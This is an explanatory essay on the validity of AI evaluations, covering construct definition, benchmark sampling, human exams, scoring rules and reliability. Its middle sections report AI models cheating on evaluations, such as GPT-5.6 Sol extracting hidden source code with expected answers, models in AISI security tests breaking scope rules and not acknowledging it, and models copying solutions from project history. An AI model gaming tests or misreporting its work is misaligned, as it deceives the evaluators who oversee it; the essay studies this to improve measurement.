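Using only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, they find decent support for the narrowest claim. Specialists wrote the questions, and specialists answer them much better than non-specialists do. But the paper doesn't compare GPQA with real graduate exams or settle whether a high score reflects scientific reasoning or a large store of facts. For every kind of claim, they also want evaluators to consider what will happen if people act on it. For example, an employer might replace staff with unsuitable software.

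### Defining a contested concept

The procedure doesn't define "reasoning", and people disagree about what the word means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend defining the concept in a separate step, an approach they take from political scientists who measure things like democracy. They distinguish the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word, from the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition specifying what to look for. Researchers write test questions and scoring rules only after they have settled on that definition.

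The main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator would choose the groups, list observable patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. Members of the groups can read the list and object that it omits slurs, or descriptions of disabled people as "inspirational". They could hardly do the same with finished scoring software. Without a definition, whoever labels the data has to decide what counts. For two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype.

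Mathematical reasoning has the same problem. MATH describes its target as problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath is concerned with AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Even evaluators who agree on the target may check different things, such as whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, or whether any steps are redundant. A model might do well by one of these standards and badly by another, even if every evaluation was done correctly.

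Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators don't always follow this order in practice, because they may have to revise their definitions for reasons of cost and feasibility. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues go further and allow evaluators to start with an existing score and work out what claim it can support. Test designers should probably define the concept first, but readers of a published score can only look for a claim narrow enough for that score to support.

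### Rewriting "the model can reason"

"The model can reason" names no tasks, no level of reliability and no setting. Here are three claims that someone might mean by it, with invented thresholds:

| Testable claim | Kind of claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools and with one attempt each, M answers at least 85% of new multiple-choice questions that specialists write to GPQA's instructions | A criterion, measured directly | A large enough set of new questions across the three sciences |
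| With web search, M answers at least 90% of the chemistry questions that one laboratory's staff ask it in a month | A criterion that GPQA doesn't measure | A sample of the staff's questions, or data showing that GPQA scores predict accuracy on them |
| Without tools, M can tell whether a conclusion follows from three to six premises at least 95% of the time, whatever the subject | A construct, deductive reasoning, under a stated definition | Premises on familiar, obscure and made-up subjects; agreement with other tests of deduction; little dependence on knowledge of the subject |

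A model could answer the science questions from memory and still misjudge whether a conclusion follows from premises about imaginary animals. It could also be excellent at deduction but know too little chemistry to be useful to the laboratory. Two people who disagree about whether the model can reason may agree on all three of these claims.

Evaluators should include the threshold in the claim before they run the test. If an evaluator picks 85% after seeing a score of 86%, the test could not have shown that the claim was false. The threshold also depends on a rule for counting an answer as correct, and evaluators should choose that rule as carefully as they choose the questions.

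### What the questions leave out and what they let in

A set of questions can omit part of the ability it is meant to test, which psychologists call construct under-representation. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) provides an example from Indian law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all four exams with objective questions, by 14 to 25 points on the three for which the study highlights the margin. On a written exam for advocates, however, all five graders gave the model a lower total than top candidates, by 9 to 50 marks. It was roughly level with them on the exam paper about advocacy and ethics and lost most of its ground on procedure and leading cases. The exams differ in more than format, so writing doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the objective results would have concluded that the model was better at law than the best human candidates.

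Questions can also require something that isn't part of the ability being tested, which psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of a numerical reasoning test on which people with a poor command of the language do badly. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, give an example for AI models. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, so a model that is bad at producing JSON can look bad at everything those benchmarks test.

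They suggest measuring the irrelevant skill separately. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems but produces valid JSON only 70% of the time, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated. Its score will be 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. If the tester then supplies the answers and asks the model only to put them into JSON, it will succeed 70% of the time, and dividing 63 by 70 recovers the 90%. The 90% is the right figure for a claim about solving the problems, and the 63% is right for a claim about how often the model will give a usable answer to a customer whose software can read only JSON.

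Irrelevant features can also raise scores. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some mathematical tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. A tester who uses mostly familiar numbers would overestimate how well the model calculates. Bean and colleagues recommend varying features that hardly affect people but may affect models, such as the number of digits or an unimportant detail in a word problem.

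Even when every question is relevant, a test may have the wrong proportion of questions on each topic. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% in law and 60% in chemistry would average 85.6% over these questions, while a model with the reverse results would average 64.4%. Yet the first model is better overall only if law matters more. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who give these question counts in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry.

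### Romantic comedies

The right proportions depend on where people will use the model. Ecological validity is the similarity between a test and that setting. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and is right about 96% of most reviews but only 80% of reviews of romantic comedies. If romantic comedies make up a share *p* of the reviews, its accuracy in per cent is

$$80p + 96(1-p) = 96 - 16p$$

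If 10% of the reviews in a test are of romantic comedies, the model's accuracy on the test will be 94.4%. On a website where they make up 70% of the reviews, the same model's accuracy will be 84.8%, even though its accuracy on each kind of review is unchanged. It will therefore make 152 mistakes per thousand reviews on the site, compared with 56 per thousand on the test.

The test may still be valid for a newspaper that reviews everything. If the evaluators publish the 96% and the 80% separately, the romantic-comedy site can put its own share into the formula and get 84.8% without running another test.

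However, the separate figures have to be precise enough. Only 50 of the 500 test reviews are of romantic comedies, and 40 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 89%. The forecast for the site then ranges from 76% to 91%, even if the 96% is exact. If 350 of the 500 reviews were of romantic comedies, the uncertainty about the 80% would shrink to about four points either way. An evaluator who knows where a model will be used should therefore draw more test queries from the kinds that are common there.

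The test and the site might differ in more than genre. The site's users may write shorter reviews or use more slang, and if that changes the 80%, the formula will be wrong. Wallach and colleagues advise evaluators to specify which cases the claim covers and then how they will sample from them. Many evaluators skip this. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that in the review of 445 benchmark papers, 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to get.

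### Borrowing exams from people

Questions from human exams are among the easiest to get. Experts have already written them, they come with an answer key and a pass mark, and thousands of people have taken them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model with human test-takers on the SAT, the GRE and other exams, and developers such as Meta and Anthropic later published similar tables.

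Sühr and colleagues argue that a human exam is an instrument calibrated to a particular population, and that its scores lose their meaning outside that population. If a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm displays 0, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Likewise, if young children took the SAT, which is designed for older teenagers, there would be no reason to interpret their scores in the usual way.

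They make this precise with a condition called measurement invariance. Let *X* be the answers to a test, *ξ* the trait it is supposed to measure, and *g* the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level *y* of the trait, where *F* is the distribution of the answers. In other words, test-takers with the same amount of the trait should give the same pattern of answers whichever group they come from. If people and models with equal ability have different chances of getting a question right, their scores aren't comparable.

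One example is a personality test statement that is supposed to measure open-mindedness. People say how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the whole test to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation in its answers to this statement, and those answers were about as closely related to neuroticism as to open-mindedness.

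The comparison covers one statement and an old model, and it treats a hundred runs of that model as a hundred individuals, which Sühr and colleagues admit is debatable. It also concerns personality, where no answer is correct. It is good evidence against describing that model's personality with that test, but weak evidence about what a medical or legal exam can show. Wang and colleagues explain how an ability test could go wrong. Quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models are usually faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Wang and colleagues want researchers to keep the methods of psychological testing and build new tests for AI.

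As an example of misplaced trust in systems that pass the bar exam, Sühr and colleagues also mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The case shows that a system can fabricate precedents in real legal work, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers knew or cared about bar exam results.

The best defense of using exams is that an evaluator can use the questions without assuming that the score measures a human trait. The answer to whether a drug is safe in pregnancy doesn't depend on who is asked, so a model that gets such questions right has at least that knowledge. *Measurement to Meaning* supports this use. It argues that a test that measures a concept badly can still justify a narrower claim, and that scores that reliably predict a useful result are valid for predicting it, even without agreement on what they measure.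 Sühr and colleagues concede part of this, since they think comparing models with people can be informative and benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

But the prediction needs its own evidence. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research linking success in licensing exams to better patient outcomes. That research is about human practitioners, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same link in software.

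### A medical licensing exam

Japan's national medical exam shows why the link might not carry over. It has 400 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and about 90% of the country's medical students pass. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams to four leading models of August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. All four would have passed both exams under the official scoring rules. The models did about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2019 one, although the 2025 answers came out after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data.

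So the claim that these models can pass the exam is well supported. They scored slightly lower on questions about patients (94.2% to 97.0%) than on general knowledge (97.6% to 99.0%), though the difference was statistically clear only for Grok-4. Their mistakes included confusing left and right on scans and choosing the wrong priority in complicated cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could be useful for teaching basic medicine but need more work and validation before anyone relies on them for clinical reasoning or patient care.

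A student with the same score has also completed six years of medical training. The exam doesn't need to test whether candidates can take a history from a frightened patient, because medical schools don't let people sit it until they have learned such skills. In the Yuan and Ming calculation, *b* is the chance that someone who lacks the practical ability passes anyway. Medical training keeps *b* low for students, but nothing comparable keeps it low for language models.

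An overall exam score leaves out how often a model answers every question about a patient correctly. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tested four models, the oldest from May 2024, on 189 cases from the Chinese licensing exam, each with two to four questions about one patient. The models answered 83.5% to 89.9% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 65.6% to 79.9% of the cases. Unrelated errors would produce about the same gap. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time would get two questions in a row right 81% of the time. Cha and colleagues calculated the figures expected from unrelated errors, and the models came within about three points of them. The gap is therefore little evidence that the models have trouble following a patient from diagnosis to treatment.

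They also put each question to the model in a separate conversation. A physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the cases, but the models never had to build on their own earlier answers. The lower figure is still more useful to a hospital, which cares about patients rather than individual questions, but it isn't evidence about whether a model can keep to a consistent plan.

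Newer models score about as high on other multiple-choice licensing exams. India PR Distribution's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE*, a July 2026 press release promoting a legal AI product, reports that the product answered 98.9% of 95 questions from India's bar exam correctly, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.5, 95.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The press release acknowledges that the exam doesn't test advocacy, judgement or negotiation. Scores again vary much more on written answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam.

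A hospital choosing an AI assistant could still begin with the medical exam. As with the test on a harmless virus, a failure would be much more informative than a pass, because nearly every system that would make a good assistant can presumably pass, and so can many that would not. The exam is an easy way to reject candidates, but to choose among those that pass, the hospital needs questions from its own wards, in the proportions its staff will ask them, and eventually trials with the staff themselves.

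## Deciding what counts as success

A hospital that has collected questions from its own wards still has to decide which answers to count as correct. If a model recommends the right drug but doesn't mention that it is dangerous to take with the patient's other medicine, one examiner might pass the answer and another fail it. Their scores would support different claims about the model, even though they read the same answers. In one evaluation from June 2026, the choice of success condition changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

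### Eleven hours or 270

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. It gave a set of software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, and tried to estimate the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). METR had introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so the horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

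METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six runs at each task and records each run as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistical methods, it fits a curve to these results, which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

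GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software for running agents. It searches for such runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before changing any scores. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these runs:

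| What happens to cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the result would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The length of task the model completes within the rules when it could also break them |
| METR leaves them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The length of task it completes in the runs where it keeps to the rules |
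| They count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | The length of task for which it can get a pass by any means |

None of these is quite the ability most readers will have in mind, which is how well the model writes software when it can't cheat. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It passes three times without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and passes five times by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs (three out of five), and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model had been unable to cheat, any number of those five runs, from none to all, might have succeeded, so its success rate without cheating is between 30% and 80%. Dropping the runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

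METR's usual rule therefore gives a cautious estimate of the model's skill, provided the reviewers catch all the cheating. It is also the most relevant rule for a customer who wants to hand over a task without supervising the model, because a program that passes its tests but doesn't work is useless to them. But METR thinks the rate of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so this customer might get a different result with a different prompt.

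METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The two larger figures, 71 and 270 hours, also extrapolate the curve well beyond the tasks themselves. METR (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs made the extrapolation less reliable, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

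A handful of tasks can move such an estimate even when there is no cheating. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, without the 34 tasks whose details were public. The estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five tasks. The 95% intervals in the table account for chance in the choice of tasks but not for doubt about the scoring rule, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours can both lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

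METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion is plausible, but the time horizon contributed little to it. The difficulty has continued with later models, and in November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

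### Rule-breaking in security tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within a defined scope. A scorer who checks only the string will count a run as a success even if the model broke the rules to get it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some of its runs. More capable models were not clearly more likely to do so.

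Asking the models didn't settle which runs to count, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than 50% of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the rule-breaking. AISI used another language model to search the records, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model can miss cases. AISI staff also review the records by hand. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated AISI's published results, though this kind of check can't rule it out.

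AISI had set up one of the tests wrongly, so the only way to pass it was to break the rules. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. Neither a pass nor a failure on this test would have been evidence about whether the model had the target ability.

Rule-breaking can still be relevant to a claim about danger. A model that defeats a real security measure it was told to leave alone has shown some skill at hacking, although not on the task the evaluators set, while a model that looks up the answer has shown none. Evaluators should therefore record why they rejected a run as well as changing its score to zero, because someone testing a different claim may need to count it differently.

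Newer models may need fewer corrections of this kind. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one developer's test of one kind of rule-breaking, so evaluators still have to check for other kinds.

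### Tests that reject correct work

A success condition can be wrong even when the model follows every rule. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real faults that were reported and fixed in public software projects. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The scorer then runs tests that the model can't see, some of them written for the original fix. The model succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

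In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of programming ability. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

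The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, and not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. Someone who applied the percentage to the whole benchmark would conclude that 297 problems were faulty. Of the 82:

- About 49 had tests that insisted on details the model had no need to reproduce. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that used any other name failed.
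- About 26 had tests for extra features. One original fix dealt with three separate faults, but the description given to the model covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the others.
- About 7 had other faults.

If all 82 problems were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Failing one of these problems would then provide almost no evidence about a model's ability.

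The audit doesn't show that the other 362 problems are sound. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work would tend to belong to problems that o3 seemed to solve every time, which nobody examined. An audit that looks only at failures will therefore usually suggest that a benchmark underestimates models.

### Passing an impossible test

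OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting was added to the software around version 4.1, so it included the setting in its fix.

This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The problems and their fixes came from public projects, and developers train models on such material. To check how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 attempts to elicit signs of it. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

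These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives an idea of how large the effect could be. For comparison, the best score had risen by 6.0 points over the previous six months.

Faulty tests make contamination more harmful. A model can solve a problem whether or not it has seen the fix if the description contains everything a programmer needs. But when the tests require a name or setting that the description doesn't state, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage, and the score on those problems mostly measures memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

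### Tests that accept wrong work

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

For this audit, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4%, both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark. But the filter may have missed some broken tasks, since nobody gave the remaining 445 the same review.

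Many of the tests were again too strict. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), whereas the agents found it in only 4.1% (about 30 tasks). Evidently, even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a test is thorough enough.

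In OpenAI's review, the agents found no fault in 72.6% of the tasks, and the engineers found none in 65.9%. The top score of 80.3% is higher than both figures, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. The tests may have been lax, or the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

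The firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, and the order of the leading systems changed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The new benchmark differs in both tasks and scoring, so the change can't be attributed to the success condition alone. Still, a buyer who used the old index to choose between the two systems could have picked the one the firm now ranks lower.

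### Correcting a score for faulty grading

If evaluators know how often their grading goes wrong, they can estimate the true success rate. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the test accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The test passes *s* of the correct answers and *f* of the rest, so

$$\text{observed pass rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

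and therefore

$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a model has an observed pass rate of 65%. If the test is strict, accepting 85% of correct answers (*s* = 0.85) and 5% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.05), the true rate is (0.65 − 0.05)/0.80 = 75%. If it is lax, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.25, the true rate is (0.65 − 0.25)/0.70 = 57%. In a thousand answers, the strict test would reject about 112 correct ones and accept about 12 wrong ones, while the lax test would reject about 29 correct ones and accept about 107 wrong ones. A reader who sees only the 65% can't tell which kind of test produced it.

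One way to estimate *f* is to submit answers that ought to fail. In discussing how to score AI agents, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. If every wrong answer had the same chance of passing, and the test accepted every correct answer, an observed pass rate of 65% on such tasks would mean a true success rate of about 44%. Other wrong answers may be easier to detect than an empty one, so the 38% is only a rough guide.

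Having experts check random samples of the passes and the failures is usually simpler. With the strict test above, they would find that about 98% of the passes and 32% of the failures were correct. The true rate is then 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.32, which is again about 75%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of *s* and *f*, but the experts must agree on what is correct. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them reported no measure of grader agreement that corrects for chance.

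Evaluators should repeat the check for each model, because *s* and *f* also depend on the kinds of answers a model gives. If two models are equally skilled, the one that tends to use the same names as the original programmers will have a higher *s*. A model that tends to exploit loopholes will have a higher *f*. A correction based on another model's answers could therefore be badly wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

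Even if the tests are faultless, a model can pass them with work that people wouldn't want to use, such as code that a project's maintainers would reject.

### Once in five or five in five

Evaluators have to decide how often a model must succeed before they will say that it is able to do something. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. For five tries:

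| Chance on each try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A model with a 90% chance of success on each try will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it also has a 41% chance of failing at least once. A model with a 10% chance on each try can look fairly capable if one success is enough, and incapable if every try must succeed.

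Tries at the same question are often not independent, because some questions may be easy for a model and others impossible. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while the second is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. If each model tries every question five times, the first will be right all five times on about 59% of the questions, and the second on 90%. Single-try accuracy can't distinguish these models, although the second would be much easier to work with once its users knew which questions to avoid.

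Real results are in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success in each run, it would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

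A time horizon also depends on the reliability level chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Both figures come from the same curve, which would put the 99% horizon at well under a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

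Repeating a test can reveal differences between models that a single run may not show. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 25 solvable problems. On the first run, the confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's scores overlapped. But Astra solved all 25 problems in each of the three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

### Easy questions, every time

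In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around consistency. Its 544 questions, which most people find easy, are arranged in groups of four closely related versions. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. A model counts as consistent only if it succeeds across repeated tries and across the different versions.

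Under the usual rule of one try per question, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be consistent over four answers, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. When one correct answer out of four was enough for each group, all five scored 100%.

Most of this drop is what we would expect from occasional errors. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 88.5% of the time. The models seem to keep the ability but make occasional mistakes, and the stricter rule counts any mistake as a failure. The mistakes do follow a pattern, since about 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

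Kelly and colleagues used a question as a starting point only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. This excluded the many easy questions that all five answered correctly, so the 86% doesn't measure how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses and tracking improvement, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. A company that wants to know how often a model will fail its own customers has to test it on questions from those customers.

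Companies also use strict scoring rules for harder work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions on a data analysis test. Its accuracy on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. An analyst could catch many errors in the second case by running each question several times and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't help in the first case.

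Faulty answer keys make high reliability especially hard to measure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected several older benchmarks and found that bad questions or wrong labels had caused more than half of the recorded errors on most of them. On one benchmark, the corrections cut the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every corrected benchmark. If a test wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, a perfect model will score about 97%, so the test can't show whether any model is reliable enough for a job that needs 99%.

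### Useful or dangerous

A claim that a model is useful usually needs a strict rule for success. Someone who delegates their accounts to a model wants them to be right every month, and gains nothing from a correct answer that they can't tell apart from four wrong ones. The evaluator should require success on every try, or at least report how often the model achieves this, and should count cheating as failure. The evaluator should also keep *f* low, because wrong work that passes the test may reach a customer.

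The exception is work that is hard to do but easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs may be happy with a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, because the program will reject the other ninety-nine. In that case, it is right to count a problem as solved if at least one try succeeds, allowing as many tries as the mathematician would be able to run.

The same rule suits most claims about danger, because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a working attack on each try, 500 independent tries give it a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. An evaluator who reported a 1% success rate as "the model can't do this" would be wrong. However, one success in many tries matters less if the first failure would alert the defenders or if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked.

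When a test measures whether a model is dangerous, the more serious grading error is rejecting an attack that would work, because a test with a low *s* can make a dangerous model look safe. This also matters for programming benchmarks, because OpenAI uses its evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes much less evidence than showing that it can do it reliably. AISI's hardest cybersecurity test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. One genuine success would have been enough to show that the model can break into such a network. Even 12 out of 12 doesn't establish that it would succeed 95% of the time, because that result is still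 compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

That claim applies to the simulated network under the test's conditions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that the models ran without their public safeguards, that no security team was there to respond, and that a technical error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably break into any well-defended company. AISI also regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

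Showing that a model can't do something takes many more attempts. If a model fails all 12 attempts at a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and at that rate an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 tries. About 300 failures in a row would bring the upper limit down to 1%. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

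## Ruling out other explanations of a pass or a failure

If a model fails 300 times in a row under the same conditions, the evaluator has learned only that it fails under those conditions. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries in daylight might fail by candlelight. A pass can also mislead, because the person may have passed for a reason unrelated to that ability.

### When an able model fails

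Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is the ability itself, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who muddles a sentence when tired hasn't forgotten the grammar. Likewise, Kevin will make more mistakes when the light is poor or somebody distracts him, but he doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin think evaluators of AI models often overlook this distinction. Language models do better on many tasks if the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. On one set of abstract pattern puzzles, results improved significantly when researchers changed only how they split the text into tokens. These changes don't alter the model's parameters, so the test conditions must explain some of its earlier failures.

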